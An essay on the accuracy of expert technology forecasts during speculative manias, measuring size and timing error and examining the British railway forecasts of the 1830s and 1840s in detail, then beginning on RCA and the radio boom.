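# How expert forecasts of a technology behave during speculative booms and the busts that follow

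## Forecasts, manias and how to measure a forecaster's error

A new technology usually attracts forecasts long before it attracts many users. Engineers estimate what it will be able to do, company heads and market researchers estimate sales, and bankers and stock analysts estimate profits. Investment often follows the forecasts, and occasionally so much arrives so quickly that the price of anything connected with the technology climbs steeply and then falls. This happened in Britain with railways in the 1830s and again in the 1840s, and in the United States with radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Enthusiasm and funding for artificial intelligence have risen and collapsed more than once since the 1950s. Each episode leaves dated predictions that anyone can check against later figures.

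### Manias, busts and bubbles

A mania, or boom, is a period in which prices and investment in a new technology rise fast, partly because buyers expect further rises. A bust is the fall in prices and funding that follows, whether or not the technology keeps spreading. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) acknowledges in *This time is different*, a study of early railway finance, that "mania" has no precise definition, and uses it to mean intense investor excitement accompanied by a flow of money and rising prices.

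"Bubble" is a more troublesome word because it has two meanings. In everyday speech it means that prices shot up and then crashed. Economists mean that prices rose higher than was justified by fundamentals, which are roughly the profits the asset would go on to earn. The British railway mania of the 1830s was a bubble only in the everyday sense. Share prices soared and collapsed, but investors kept paying for construction, and Odlyzko finds that by the mid-1840s they were earning above-market returns.

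Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, call any sharp rise and fall a "boom and bust episode" and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which investors were fooled. They admit that a foolish purchase and a reasonable bet that lost look the same afterwards. In their telephone example, shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company, with a face value of $100, sold for only $50 in mid-1879. Then Western Union, the leading telegraph operator, agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last of the same shares sold for $600. Shares in the successor company doubled to $296 by March 1883 and lost half their value by the summer of 1884, while litigation over Bell's patent continued. Goldfarb and Kirsch could not determine from the surviving sources whether the buyers at $600 were fools or were paying more because the company had just disposed of its main rival.

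Some economists doubt that "bubble" is a useful category. Eugene Fama, who developed the theory that market prices reflect the available information, said in 2010 that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight", according to Econlib's *Eugene Fama*. Shiller (2014), in his Nobel lecture *Speculative Asset Prices*, disagrees and describes a bubble as a social epidemic in which news of rising prices excites investors, who pass on stories that seem to justify the prices, and the stories bring in more buyers. He does not think a bubble has to burst for good, and points out that the stock market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reflated within a few years.

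Judging a forecast doesn't require settling this argument. "Mania" and "bust" describe only how prices and money moved, and a revenue forecast can be compared with actual revenue whether or not the share price was rational. The share price is also poor evidence about the technology. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932 while radio continued to spread. In 1855, after the second railway mania had ended badly, *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age as machinery but added that "commercially, they are great failures."

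### Four kinds of forecast, and who makes them

That split verdict is possible because people forecast several different things about a technology. A capability forecast is about what the technology will be able to do, and when. A demand forecast is about how much people will use it or how much revenue it will bring in. A cost forecast covers the expense of building or running it, and a return forecast covers the profit or dividend on the money invested. The return depends on the other three, and also on how many competitors enter the market and what the investor paid for the shares, so a return forecast can be wrong even when the other three are right.

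Digital music is a small example. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein describes MP3 compression as a solved design problem because it shrank music files drastically while keeping acceptable sound. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that the public wanted music in this form. But record companies had no licensing agreements for it or workable way to collect payment, and the industry's revenues fell. A forecaster in the late 1990s could have been right about capability and usage but badly wrong about revenue. Usage and revenue are both measures of demand, so it matters which one a forecaster meant.

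An insider is a forecaster who builds, sells, finances or researches the technology and may gain from belief in it. A professor who needs a grant is an insider, and so is an analyst whose bank earns fees from the companies under review. A canal owner who writes against a railway also has money at stake, but is not an insider because he gains from disbelief. Insiders are often the best-informed people available, which makes their forecasts hard to discount on principle. Still, a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The value of that independence depends on how wrong insiders' forecasts have been.

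### Size error and timing error

One can measure a forecast's error in two ways. The size error is the forecast value divided by the actual value on the target date, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too high. The timing error is how many years before or after the target date the actual value reached the forecast value.

Suppose an analyst predicts that an industry will sell 100 units in a certain year, and it sells 50. The size error is 2. If sales then grow by 20% a year, they will pass 100 eventually, and the question is when. After t years the actual figure A has become A × (1 + g)^t, where g is the yearly growth rate. Setting that equal to the forecast F and solving for t gives the delay:

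delay in years = ln(F / A) / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example ln(2) is 0.693 and ln(1.2) is 0.182, so the forecast comes true 3.8 years late. The same size error means very different delays at different growth rates:

| Size error | Growth of 5% a year | Growth of 20% a year | Growth of 100% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 4.6 years late | 1.2 years late | 0.3 years late |
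| 2 | 14.2 years late | 3.8 years late | 1 year late |
| 10 | 47.2 years late | 12.6 years late | 3.3 years late |

A forecast of something that doubles every year can be ten times too high and still come true a little over three years late, while a much smaller overestimate for a slow-growing industry can take a decade or more to come true. This is one reason two people can disagree about whether the same forecast was bad. An engineer may regard a delay of 3.8 years as a detail, but for an investor who needs a return of 8% a year, the same revenue arriving 3.8 years late is worth about a quarter less.

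The formula assumes steady growth after the target date. If the quantity levels off below the forecast, or shrinks, the forecast never comes true and there is no delay to compute. If the forecast was too low, the result is negative, meaning that the quantity reached the forecast level before the target date, and the relevant growth rate is the one before that date. Many capability forecasts predict a yes-or-no event, such as a machine beating the world chess champion, so only the timing error applies to them.

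### Bias and calibration

Any single forecast can miss through bad luck. Bias is error that leans the same way across many forecasts, so it does not average out. An ordinary average of ratios can suggest a bias where there is none. If one forecast is double the actual figure and another is half of it, the ratios of forecast to actual are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests optimism. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, which correctly shows no bias. If an industry's forecasts are reliably twice the actual figure, a reader can halve the next one to correct for the bias. This kind of correction won't make any particular forecast reliable if the forecasts scatter between a tenth and twenty times the actual figure.

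Forecasters who state probabilities can also be judged on their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) note in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that calibration can be checked only for a collection of forecasts, because an individual forecast has only one outcome to compare it with.

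One missed date is weak evidence that a forecaster was overconfident. Suppose an engineer gives a 70% chance that a machine will be on sale by a certain year, and the year passes without it. This would happen to a perfectly calibrated engineer three times in ten. If the engineer was overconfident and should have said 40%, the chance of a miss was 60% instead of 30%, so the miss doubles the odds that 40% was the right forecast rather than 70%. Five misses out of five would multiply those odds by 32, provided the five forecasts were independent. Forecasts from the same boom rarely are, because they tend to share the same assumptions about growth and the same supply of easy money. When the money stops they fail together, so a hundred failed forecasts from one mania may provide little more evidence than a handful.

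A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, one forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and another gives 50% every day. If it rains on exactly the odd days, both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. During manias, forecasters usually name a year or a sum without attaching a probability, so only the size error and the timing error can be measured.

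### Three traps in judging old forecasts

People mostly remember the forecasts that were badly wrong. Odlyzko complains that the literature on manias consists largely of cases that ended in collapse, and he quotes the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who said in the 1989 edition of *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* that he would study only expansions that culminated in a financial crisis. Forecasts drawn only from such cases will look too high, because the booms whose forecasts came true are left out. Pessimistic forecasts are selected in the same way. The journalist Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, repeats the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, but hardly anyone collects the dull forecasts from that year that were about right. The way to avoid this bias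 is to choose the set of forecasts before looking up the outcomes, for instance by taking every forecast that one firm published in one year.

**Distant dates.** Suppose that in 2016 one researcher predicted a certain machine for 2020 and another predicted it for 2060, and that in 2026 it still does not exist. Only the first forecast can be scored, and it was too early. Until the machine arrives, every forecast that can be scored will have been too early, so a tally of them will make the field look more optimistic than it was. The problem is acute for artificial general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues take to mean, primarily, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

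When a forecaster has updated the same prediction several times, the revisions offer a partial check on the forecasts before the outcome is known. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a test by the economist William Nordhaus: if each estimate makes full use of the earlier ones, the revisions should average zero and should not predict one another. A launch date that slips by a year every year fails this test.

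**Shifting definitions.** What happens often differs slightly from what was forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median answer of 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. The answers are 69 years apart, although both questions concerned what machines could do, not how soon employers would adopt them. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. A historian scoring an old prediction of "thinking machines" faces the same ambiguity and usually cannot ask the forecaster what the phrase meant. It is fairest to score the original wording, and to score both readings where it allows two.

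### Amara's law

The best-known general claim about such errors is Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an engineer and long-time president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, opens with the saying, but nobody seems to have found its first appearance. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that it was probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo added that Amara did not name the law, felt uncomfortable about having it named after him, and considered it more an observation than a law.

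The idea that people overestimate what one year can bring and underestimate what five or ten can was in print by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted it as "a modern maxim" in a footnote to *Libraries of the Future*. He had written that computer memories of a hundred million bits or more might be available well before 1970. The footnote reports that manufacturers soon afterwards announced units of 18 million bits, up to four per computer, for delivery in 1966. The largest memory at the time of the announcement held fewer than ten million bits. Bill Gates published another version of the maxim in 1996, comparing two years with ten, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

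These versions disagree about where the short run ends. In Licklider's and Gates's versions, a ten-year forecast will be too low. Ridley says people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen, which makes a ten-year forecast too high. If the law doesn't specify a horizon, a believer can answer any disappointment by asking for more time. The law also fits only technologies that lasted, since nobody looks back on an abandoned invention and concludes that its long-run effect was underestimated. The word "effect" is ambiguous too. Greenstein takes it to be mainly about demand. He thinks early forecasters are seldom naive about the technology and more often overlook obstacles such as procurement, training and compatibility. If he is right, forecasts of capability should be more accurate than forecasts of demand.

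Stated in terms of size error, the law can be tested against old forecasts. If it holds for a given technology and kind of forecast, the size error should be above 1 for predictions about the next few years and below 1 for predictions ten or twenty years ahead. The law fails for a boom if the long-range forecasts were also too high or the short-range ones were too low.

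## British railways from the 1830s to 1850

Before 1830 hardly anyone planned a railway to carry passengers. The promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, expected its business to come mainly from cotton, coal and cattle. Their prospectus assumed that only half of the stage-coach passengers between the two cities would switch to the train. In 1825 Sir John Barrow, a writer known for promoting exploration, predicted that people would no sooner trust themselves to a steam engine going at eighteen or twenty miles an hour than let themselves be fired off on a rocket. The line opened in September 1830, and within two years it was carrying between 1,050 and 1,200 passengers a day, compared with about 450 on the coaches before the line opened.

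Two manias followed. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year is a fair measure of the excitement. It rose to 956 miles in 1836, fell to 91 in 1843 and reached 4,538 in 1846. The best-known index of railway shares lost 64% of its value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

Promoters used the same method to forecast revenue in the railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s. The 1830s forecasts came close to what the lines earned a few years after opening, but the 1840s forecasts were far too high. Most of the evidence comes from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a book-length manuscript that he labelled a preliminary version. Other economic historians dispute his view that the investors of the 1840s were irrational.

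### How the traffic takers worked

Traffic takers, a small profession that existed from about 1832 to 1846, produced the revenue forecasts. Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised their method for the company's hearings in Parliament in 1832, and it soon became standard.

Traffic takers forecast a railway's revenue from counts of the stage-coaches passing well-chosen points on the roads, made day and night for two weeks. Official records showed each coach's capacity, because owners paid tax on a licensed number of seats, and traffic takers generally assumed that coaches ran about 60% full. They then doubled the number of passengers, because they expected the railway to attract new travellers, and assumed a fare of two old pence a mile (240 to the pound). For freight, they counted only goods that already moved by road in the direction of the line, priced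 them at railway rates, which were lower, and did not double them. The total was the forecast for every year once the line was established, with no allowance for later growth.

The statistician George Porter described a coach licensed to carry 15 people a day over the 112 miles from London to Birmingham. Its annual capacity was 15 × 112 × 365, or 613,200 passenger-miles (a passenger-mile is one person travelling one mile). At 60% full, it carried 367,920. Doubling that to estimate rail traffic gives 735,840 passenger-miles, which would earn £6,132 a year at two pence each. A traffic taker made this calculation for every coach on the route.

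In 1832 the secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway presumed that a railway would at least double traffic on the route, but the company had only two earlier railways to learn from. Passenger numbers had nearly tripled between Liverpool and Manchester, and on the small Stockton and Darlington line they had risen from three or four a day to between 80 and 100. Parliament passed the company's bill, and later promoters cited the decision as a precedent.

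Promoters usually estimated profit by deducting a third of revenue for running expenses. The engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway admitted to Parliament that these expenses were hard to estimate, and he justified the figure mainly on the grounds that most other companies had used it. Promoters then divided the profit by the engineers' estimate of construction cost to get the return that shareholders could expect. Canal owners, landowners and rival companies often hired their own experts to attack these figures, so a forecast usually had to withstand hostile criticism at a hearing.

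Nearly everyone seems to have assumed that traffic would jump when a railway opened, keep growing for a year or two and then stay level. Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, reports that he could not find any prospectus from before 1850 that projected continuing growth in traffic.

### The forecasts of 1836

In 1975 the historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 forecasts for six prominent railways with their results in 1843. The six lines accounted for about a sixth of all the capital in British railways. Odlyzko added up Reed's figures, which give these totals:

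| | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 | Size error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost | £5,687,000 | £11,597,000 | 0.49 |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 1.11 |
| Freight revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 1.51 |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £841,000 | 1.24 |
| Running expenses | £461,000 | £320,000 | 1.44 |
| Profit before interest | £585,000 | £520,000 | 1.13 |
| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% | 2.3 |

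Revenue was 80% of the forecast, ranging from 60% to 106% on individual lines. Construction cost 204% of the estimate, which accounts for nearly all of the disappointing return. If the six lines had cost what their engineers estimated, their 1843 profit would have been a 9.1% return. The freight forecasts were worse than the passenger forecasts, partly because canals competed for goods. When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, the operators of the local canal, which already ran past the merchants' warehouses, cut their charges to the railway's level and improved their service.

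Odlyzko thinks the revenue forecasts deserve more credit than this, because investors in the second mania made their decisions in 1845 and 1846, when revenue was higher. Mergers make it hard to follow the six lines past 1843, so he extrapolated. Revenue per mile across the industry grew by 13.5% between 1843 and 1845, and he assumes at least 15% for these lines, which would bring them to about 92% of the forecast. The worst of the six, the Birmingham and Gloucester, had been running without its planned connection to Bristol, and its traffic rose by 67% between 1844 and 1845, after the connection opened. He concludes that by 1845 the forecasts were within 5 or 10% of actual revenue, which is closer than modern planners of large transport projects usually get.

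The traffic takers' forecasts were close to actual revenue only in the mid-1840s. They forecast that revenue would reach a certain level soon after a line opened and then stay there. Actual revenue started below that level, reached it in the mid-1840s and kept rising. Odlyzko concedes that his praise applies only to a brief period around 1845.

The London and South Western Railway had a similar record. Its revenue in 1845 fell between two forecasts made by the standard method, £344,285 and £354,935. In 1837 the company's directors had also counted some other sources of traffic and announced the "absolute certainty" of at least £402,654, which revenue still had not reached in 1846.

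The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway shows how a poor method could give a good answer. Its 1838 forecast was for 341,421 passengers a year, travelling 29 miles on average and paying two pence a mile. In the first half of 1843 the line carried 50% more passengers than the forecast for a half-year, but the average trip was only 23.3 miles and the average fare only 1.31 pence. Passenger revenue is the product of the three quantities, so the ratio of actual to forecast revenue was:

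1.50 × 0.803 × 0.655 = 0.79

Three large errors had left passenger revenue only about a fifth below the forecast. Revenue then grew, and in the year to June 1845 the line earned £82,300 from passengers against a forecast of £82,600.

Errors in the railway forecasts of the 1830s offset one another, which left the revenue forecasts fairly accurate overall. Odlyzko attributes this to luck, but the errors were not independent. Lower fares attract more passengers, as he notes, and many of the unexpected passengers were making short local trips, which raised the passenger count and lowered the average distance. The errors were therefore likely to cancel in part, but they were not certain to cancel so closely. On the Glasgow, Paisley, Kilmarnock and Ayr Railway, for example, revenue in 1844–45 was 36% below the forecast.

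### The belief that traffic had exceeded all expectations

By the mid-1840s almost everyone in Britain, including critics of the railways, believed that traffic on the early lines had far exceeded the forecasts. The belief survived because "traffic" could mean either passengers or revenue. Samuel Smiles, a railway company secretary, drew up a table of 13 railways. Their passenger numbers in 1846 were 230% of the estimates, and their freight tonnage was 250%. His table left out revenue, which was close to the estimates because the extra passengers took shorter trips at lower fares.

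Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer and writer on science, had given some scientific authority to the belief that railways would multiply passenger traffic. In December 1835 he advised investors to expect twice as many passengers on a railway as on the road before it. He raised this to three times in June 1836, and two months later he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the increase was fourfold. Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data. Within a week the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway had cited his figure in a printed report to shareholders and pointed out that their own forecast assumed that traffic would not quite double. Porter, who was head of statistics at the Board of Trade, published the fourfold figure in 1838 and left it unchanged in his 1851 edition, after the crash.

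A short calculation would have exposed the mistake. Promoters in 1836 had forecast an average return of about 11.7%. Construction had since cost about twice the estimates, and running expenses were taking 42% of revenue instead of 33%, which left £58 of every £100 instead of £67. If revenue had exactly matched the forecasts, the return would have been:

11.7% × (58 ÷ 67) ÷ 2 = 5.1%

Railway shares were in fact paying about 5%. Had revenue been double the forecasts, they would have been paying about 10%.

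The belief made investors treat the traffic takers' forecasts as a minimum. For the lines that Parliament authorised in 1845, the forecasts added up to £2.85 million of yearly profit on £40.9 million of capital, a return of 7%, but investors were hoping for 10%. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway told shareholders that he personally doubted whether the existing 10% dividend could last, and the shares fell about 5% within days.

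### The lines of the 1840s

*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) estimates that promoters promised investors an average of about £2,000 a year in revenue for each mile of new line, and that the new lines earned roughly £1,000 to £1,500. The promised revenue was 1.3 to 2 times what the lines earned. Promoters also said that the lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build, but they cost 50 to 100% more. A line that earned £1,250 a mile each year, spent 40% of that on running expenses and cost £35,000 a mile to build would have returned 2.1% a year.

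The East Anglian Railway, a merger of three lines authorised in 1845, was one of the worst cases. Its promoters had planned 87 miles of track and forecast a cost of £8,786 a mile, revenue of £1,070 a mile and a return of nearly 8%. By the end of 1848 the company had 68 miles in service and no construction under way. Each mile had cost £18,342, just over double the estimate. Revenue was still only £687 a mile in 1855, after years of service in a stable economy.

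Newer lines did worse than older ones even within the same company. A shareholders' committee examined the accounts of the York and North Midland Railway and found that, after interest on debt, lines authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65%, those authorised in 1845 were earning 4.15%, and those authorised in 1846 were earning only 0.07%.

Engineers' cost estimates were too low by a similar proportion in both manias. Odlyzko says engineers routinely left out large, unavoidable expenses, and that knowledgeable people in the industry knew this. Many outsiders expected the problem to disappear with experience. In December 1844 *The Times* claimed that almost anyone familiar with the subject would agree that companies could now build the existing railways for half what they had cost. But the industry's average construction cost fell only from £35,700 a mile in 1844 to £35,200 in 1850. Doubling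 the engineers' estimates would have given roughly the right cost in the 1830s and a slightly too high one in the 1840s.

Revenue forecasts had no such stable bias, and people paid less attention to them as the mania grew. By 1845 investors were judging a new railway mainly by the famous names on its provisional committee, the backers listed in the prospectus. Early in 1846 the House of Commons, overwhelmed with proposals, told its committees that they no longer had to report on expected traffic. J. Scott, who wrote a legal guide for promoters, approved because he thought investors' willingness to put up money had practically settled the question. By 1847 the traffic takers, who prepared the forecasts, had lost their work in Parliament. However, most of the lines that did so badly by 1850 had gone through Parliament before then, so the traffic takers' forecasts were at fault.

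### Adding up the forecasts

Odlyzko argues that anyone who added up the forecasts could have seen that something was wrong. Porter's book contained an estimate that passengers in England and Wales had travelled about 358 million passenger-miles by stage-coach in 1834. Applying the traffic takers' method to the whole country at once gives:

358 million × 2 × 2 pence = 1,433 million pence, or about £6 million a year

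This is what a railway network would earn from passengers if it replaced all those coaches. Including Scotland would raise the figure, and excluding coach routes with no planned railway would lower it by about as much. In 1845 railways earned £56 from freight for every £100 from passengers, so freight would add roughly £3 million. The method therefore gives an estimated revenue of about £9 million for all the railways in Britain.

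The forecasts for individual lines implied total railway revenue of about £24 million a year. This is an estimate, because Odlyzko did not add up every forecast. Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of line between 1844 and 1846, and the lines of 1845 were forecast to earn 11.4% of their construction cost in revenue each year. At that rate and £20,000 a mile, the 8,000 miles would earn about £18 million, on top of the roughly £6 million that open lines were already earning. By late 1846 investors were committed to at least £200 million of capital, and those hoping for a 10% return after running expenses needed revenue of about £30 million a year.

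Odlyzko's main explanation for the gap is double counting. Suppose 100 people a day travel by coach between two towns, and three companies each propose a railway on that route. Each company's traffic taker counts the same 100 people and doubles the number, so the three forecasts add up to 600 passengers a day, although the method gives only 200 for the whole route. Long journeys were also counted more than once, because a traveller crossing several counties could appear in the forecast of every line that might carry him part of the way. Members of parliamentary committees often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing proposals, and the traffic takers usually said they had not.

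John Stuart Mill had raised this objection in the 1830s, when he doubted that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable. Both were doing well in 1845. Most passengers made local trips, and the two lines were far enough apart that they seldom competed for this traffic. In the 1840s companies built lines much closer together. The promoters of a line to Harrogate expected a monopoly and £20,000 a year, but the town ended up with three railways and the line earned £10,557.

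Double counting was probably not the only cause. During the second mania, some traffic takers tripled the number of coach passengers instead of doubling it, or counted other kinds of traveller as well. Fares also fell from about 1.8 pence a mile in 1845 to 1.5 pence in 1848, while forecasters still generally assumed two pence.

British railways took £14.4 million in 1851. The combined forecasts of £24 million were about 1.7 times that figure, and the £9 million from the national calculation was about 0.6 of it, mainly because freight revenue had grown to £6.9 million, more than twice what the calculation allowed. Odlyzko's check would therefore have been a poor forecast, but it is useful because it gives a very different total from the separate forecasts while using the same method. An investor who noticed the difference would have had to ask which total was wrong. A believer in economic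 growth could have defended the £24 million only by expecting revenue to grow by 26% a year from 1845 to 1851. It grew by about 16% a year, with a great deal of new track.

The industry's revenue doubled from about £12 million in 1849 to about £24 million in 1857, so the forecasts' timing was off by about six years. By 1860 the network had grown to about 10,000 miles, close to the length the forecasts had assumed. The growth came too late for shareholders who had been paying for construction since 1845. The average dividend on ordinary railway shares was 1.83% in 1850, according to Odlyzko (2024), *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, and still only 3.06% in 1858, when British government bonds paid between 3 and 3.5% without the risk.

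### The sceptics

John Ramsay McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the 1840s, thought from 1832 onwards that railways would be good for the country and bad for their shareholders. He was wrong about the lines of the 1830s, which came to pay a satisfactory return. In 1846 he wrote that a large proportion of the schemes before Parliament "can hardly fail of being ruinous to their projectors". This time he was right, and if anything too mild, because the older lines suffered as well. But Odlyzko notes that McCulloch never backed his opinion with figures. A forecaster who predicts losses in every boom will be right about the booms that end in losses, so McCulloch's success in 1846 is weak evidence that he understood how the mania of the 1840s differed from that of the 1830s.

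Lardner came much closer. In a 53-page survey of railways in the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846, he observed that existing lines needed revenue of £3,000 a mile to pay about 5%. For 9,000 miles of line to earn as much per mile, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers would have to rise from about 34 million to 153 million. He then wrote that space did not allow him to pursue the subject. Nearly all the British reviewers ignored the passage.

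Lardner's record gave little reason to trust him on the subject. He was the source of the fourfold increase that had misled investors for ten years, and in the late 1830s he had been the most prominent doubter of transatlantic steamship travel, shortly before it began. Odlyzko thinks he went wrong about steamships because he used old figures for engine efficiency and did not expect engines to keep improving. By 1841 Lardner was writing about continuous progress. He had left Britain in 1840 after eloping with another man's wife, and Odlyzko suggests that distance from London helped him see the mania clearly.

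James Morrison, a merchant and Member of Parliament who wanted lower fares and eventual state ownership of the railways, made the most accurate long-range forecast. In 1846 he pointed out that £560 million of railway capital earning 5% would produce £28 million a year, enough to pay the interest on the national debt, and he thought railway profits might reach this sum in 20 or 30 years. Total capital reached £560 million after 26 years, in 1872, and profits before interest on borrowing reached £28 million three years later.

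Morrison's forecast reflected some insight. In 1836, when most people expected railway traffic to level off, he told Parliament that economic and technical progress would continue for a long time. But Odlyzko picked the forecast out of a large literature after he knew the outcome, and some forecasts in a literature that size will come true by chance. Morrison was less accurate about the size of the network. Odlyzko calculates that Morrison's figures implied about 28,000 miles of railway, but Britain had only about 20,000 even in 1914. Morrison also does not seem to have noticed that investors were counting on profits of about £28 million by 1850 or 1851, not in the 1870s.

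### How irrational were the investors?

Odlyzko calls the revenue expectations of the 1840s a collective hallucination, because the figures needed to refute them had been published. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges investors less harshly. He used weekly share prices and dividends from 1843 to 1850 to compare the dividend yields (dividend divided by share price) of the established railways and the 22 largest other companies on the London market, allowing for each company's size and riskiness. A low yield means buyers are paying a lot for each pound of dividend, which makes sense if they expect the dividend to rise.

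On current dividends alone, railway shares looked significantly overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks. When Campbell included actual dividend changes over the following two years, the overpricing disappeared. With six years of changes included, the shares again looked overpriced, in 41 weeks. He also found that railways with low yields raised their dividends faster over the next two years, but that this relationship reversed in the fourth and fifth years. He concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted, because they priced railway shares consistently with other shares and foresaw that dividends would rise until 1847, but did not foresee the fall that followed.

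Campbell thinks the fall was hard to predict. Most railways had been paying dividends only since 1840, so investors had little history to go on. Potato blight appeared in the autumn of 1845, a financial crisis struck in 1847, and the new lines took business from the old ones.

The last of these causes seems to have mattered most and was the easiest to foresee, since the mileage Parliament had authorised was public knowledge by August 1846. Campbell's own figures show that the revenue of the ten largest railways rose by 44% between 1847 and 1850, despite the crisis, while their mileage rose by 110%. Across the whole industry, revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850. The economic downturn may explain when share prices fell, but it can't explain why the lines of 1846 earned so much less than those from before 1845.

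Campbell's main results also cover only railways that were already paying dividends, while the worst forecasts were for lines that did not yet exist. He shows that investors valued the new companies less highly, relative to the capital invested, than the established ones. They therefore made some allowance for risk, but we cannot tell from this comparison whether they allowed enough. His findings are compatible with Odlyzko's account of the forecasts, since investors can price shares sensibly for the next two years while relying on revenue forecasts for 1850 that cannot all come true.

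Odlyzko seems too harsh in treating the error as obvious. He has read very widely in the period's newspapers and pamphlets and has found nobody who published the full calculation. *The Times* and *The Economist* both opposed the scale of the mania, but they argued that the country could not afford to build so many lines at once and rarely asked whether the lines would be profitable after they opened. The facts were available. Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The role of the media in a bubble*, find that the press mainly contributed factual information that investors could use, even though some railway papers also sold favourable coverage.

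Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive investor records and found that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. These findings count against the explanation that promoters knowingly used false forecasts to cheat an ignorant public. They suggest that many insiders believed the revenue forecasts, and they limit how much an outsider could have learned by watching where insiders invested. Insiders may still have known that the construction estimates left out large expenses, since people who know this can still expect a line to be profitable.

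### Gloom after the crash

Forecasts of returns fell more slowly than the returns did. Near the end of 1847, the politician Thomas Gisborne still expected railways to pay 7%, while James Aytoun, who was heavily involved in promoting them, thought many lines would pay only 3 or 4%. Aytoun's figure was pessimistic for its time but still about twice the average dividend of 1850.

During the bust, forecasts of traffic were too low. In September 1849, with railway shares near their lowest point, *The Times* advised shareholders not to sell, because it expected the country's traffic to at least nearly double by 1875. Odlyzko calls this a bold forecast for the period, since population growth alone would have increased traffic by only about 47%. Robert Lucas Nash, a financial analyst whose work had helped to bring share prices down the year before, dismissed the estimate as "visionary". Railway revenue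 doubled in eight years, about 18 years sooner than the newspaper had forecast for traffic.

In 1855 Edwin Chattaway, a railway manager, published a well-regarded survey of the industry in which he wrote that traffic seemed to have reached its peak and that, with a few exceptions, any appreciable increase was very unlikely. A year later the engineer Robert Stephenson reminded his colleagues that no railway had ever failed to increase its annual traffic. Railway revenue rose from £17.2 million in 1853 to £119.8 million in 1913.

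These errors follow the pattern of Amara's law, with forecasts for the next five years too high and forecasts for the next 25 too low. But different people made the two sets of forecasts, the high ones during the mania and the low ones after the crash, so we cannot tell from the railways whether the length of the forecast or the state of the market was responsible. Some long-range forecasts made during the mania were also too high. Odlyzko finds that most observers around 1845 expected railways to replace nearly all the main roads, which meant at least 20,000 miles of track, and many thought this would happen within a few years. Britain had 6,805 miles in 1853 and did not reach 20,000 until about 1914.

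The forecasters who were too optimistic in 1845 and those who were too pessimistic in 1855 both assumed that traffic on an open railway would soon stop growing. During the mania, double counting and the belief in a fourfold increase inflated forecasts by more than this assumption lowered them. After the crash, nothing offset the assumption, and people took the disappointing revenue of 1850 to be the most that the railways would ever earn.

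## Radio in the 1920s and 1930s

Radio began as a way to send telegraph messages without wires. General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 from the American branch of Marconi's wireless company, and transoceanic messages still brought in just over half its income in 1921. The US government issued the first broadcasting licences that September. By 1924, according to *Economics of the Radio Industry* (Jome, 1925), sales of equipment, much of it for home listening, made up 92.5% of RCA's income.

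RCA's shares rose 13-fold in under four years, from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929. *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949*, by the trade editor Caldwell (1950), reports that Americans' yearly spending on radio equipment only about doubled between 1925 and 1929. The shares fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch, who put all three share prices on the same basis, find that the shares did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s, even after adjusting for dividends.

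Other accounts give different prices because RCA split each share into five in 1929. Time (1937) reported prices of $549 in 1929 and $2.50 in 1932, but the first is for an old share and the second is for one of the five new ones. Adjusted for the split, the loss was about 98%. Comparing the two prices directly gives 99.5%.

### Sarnoff's music box

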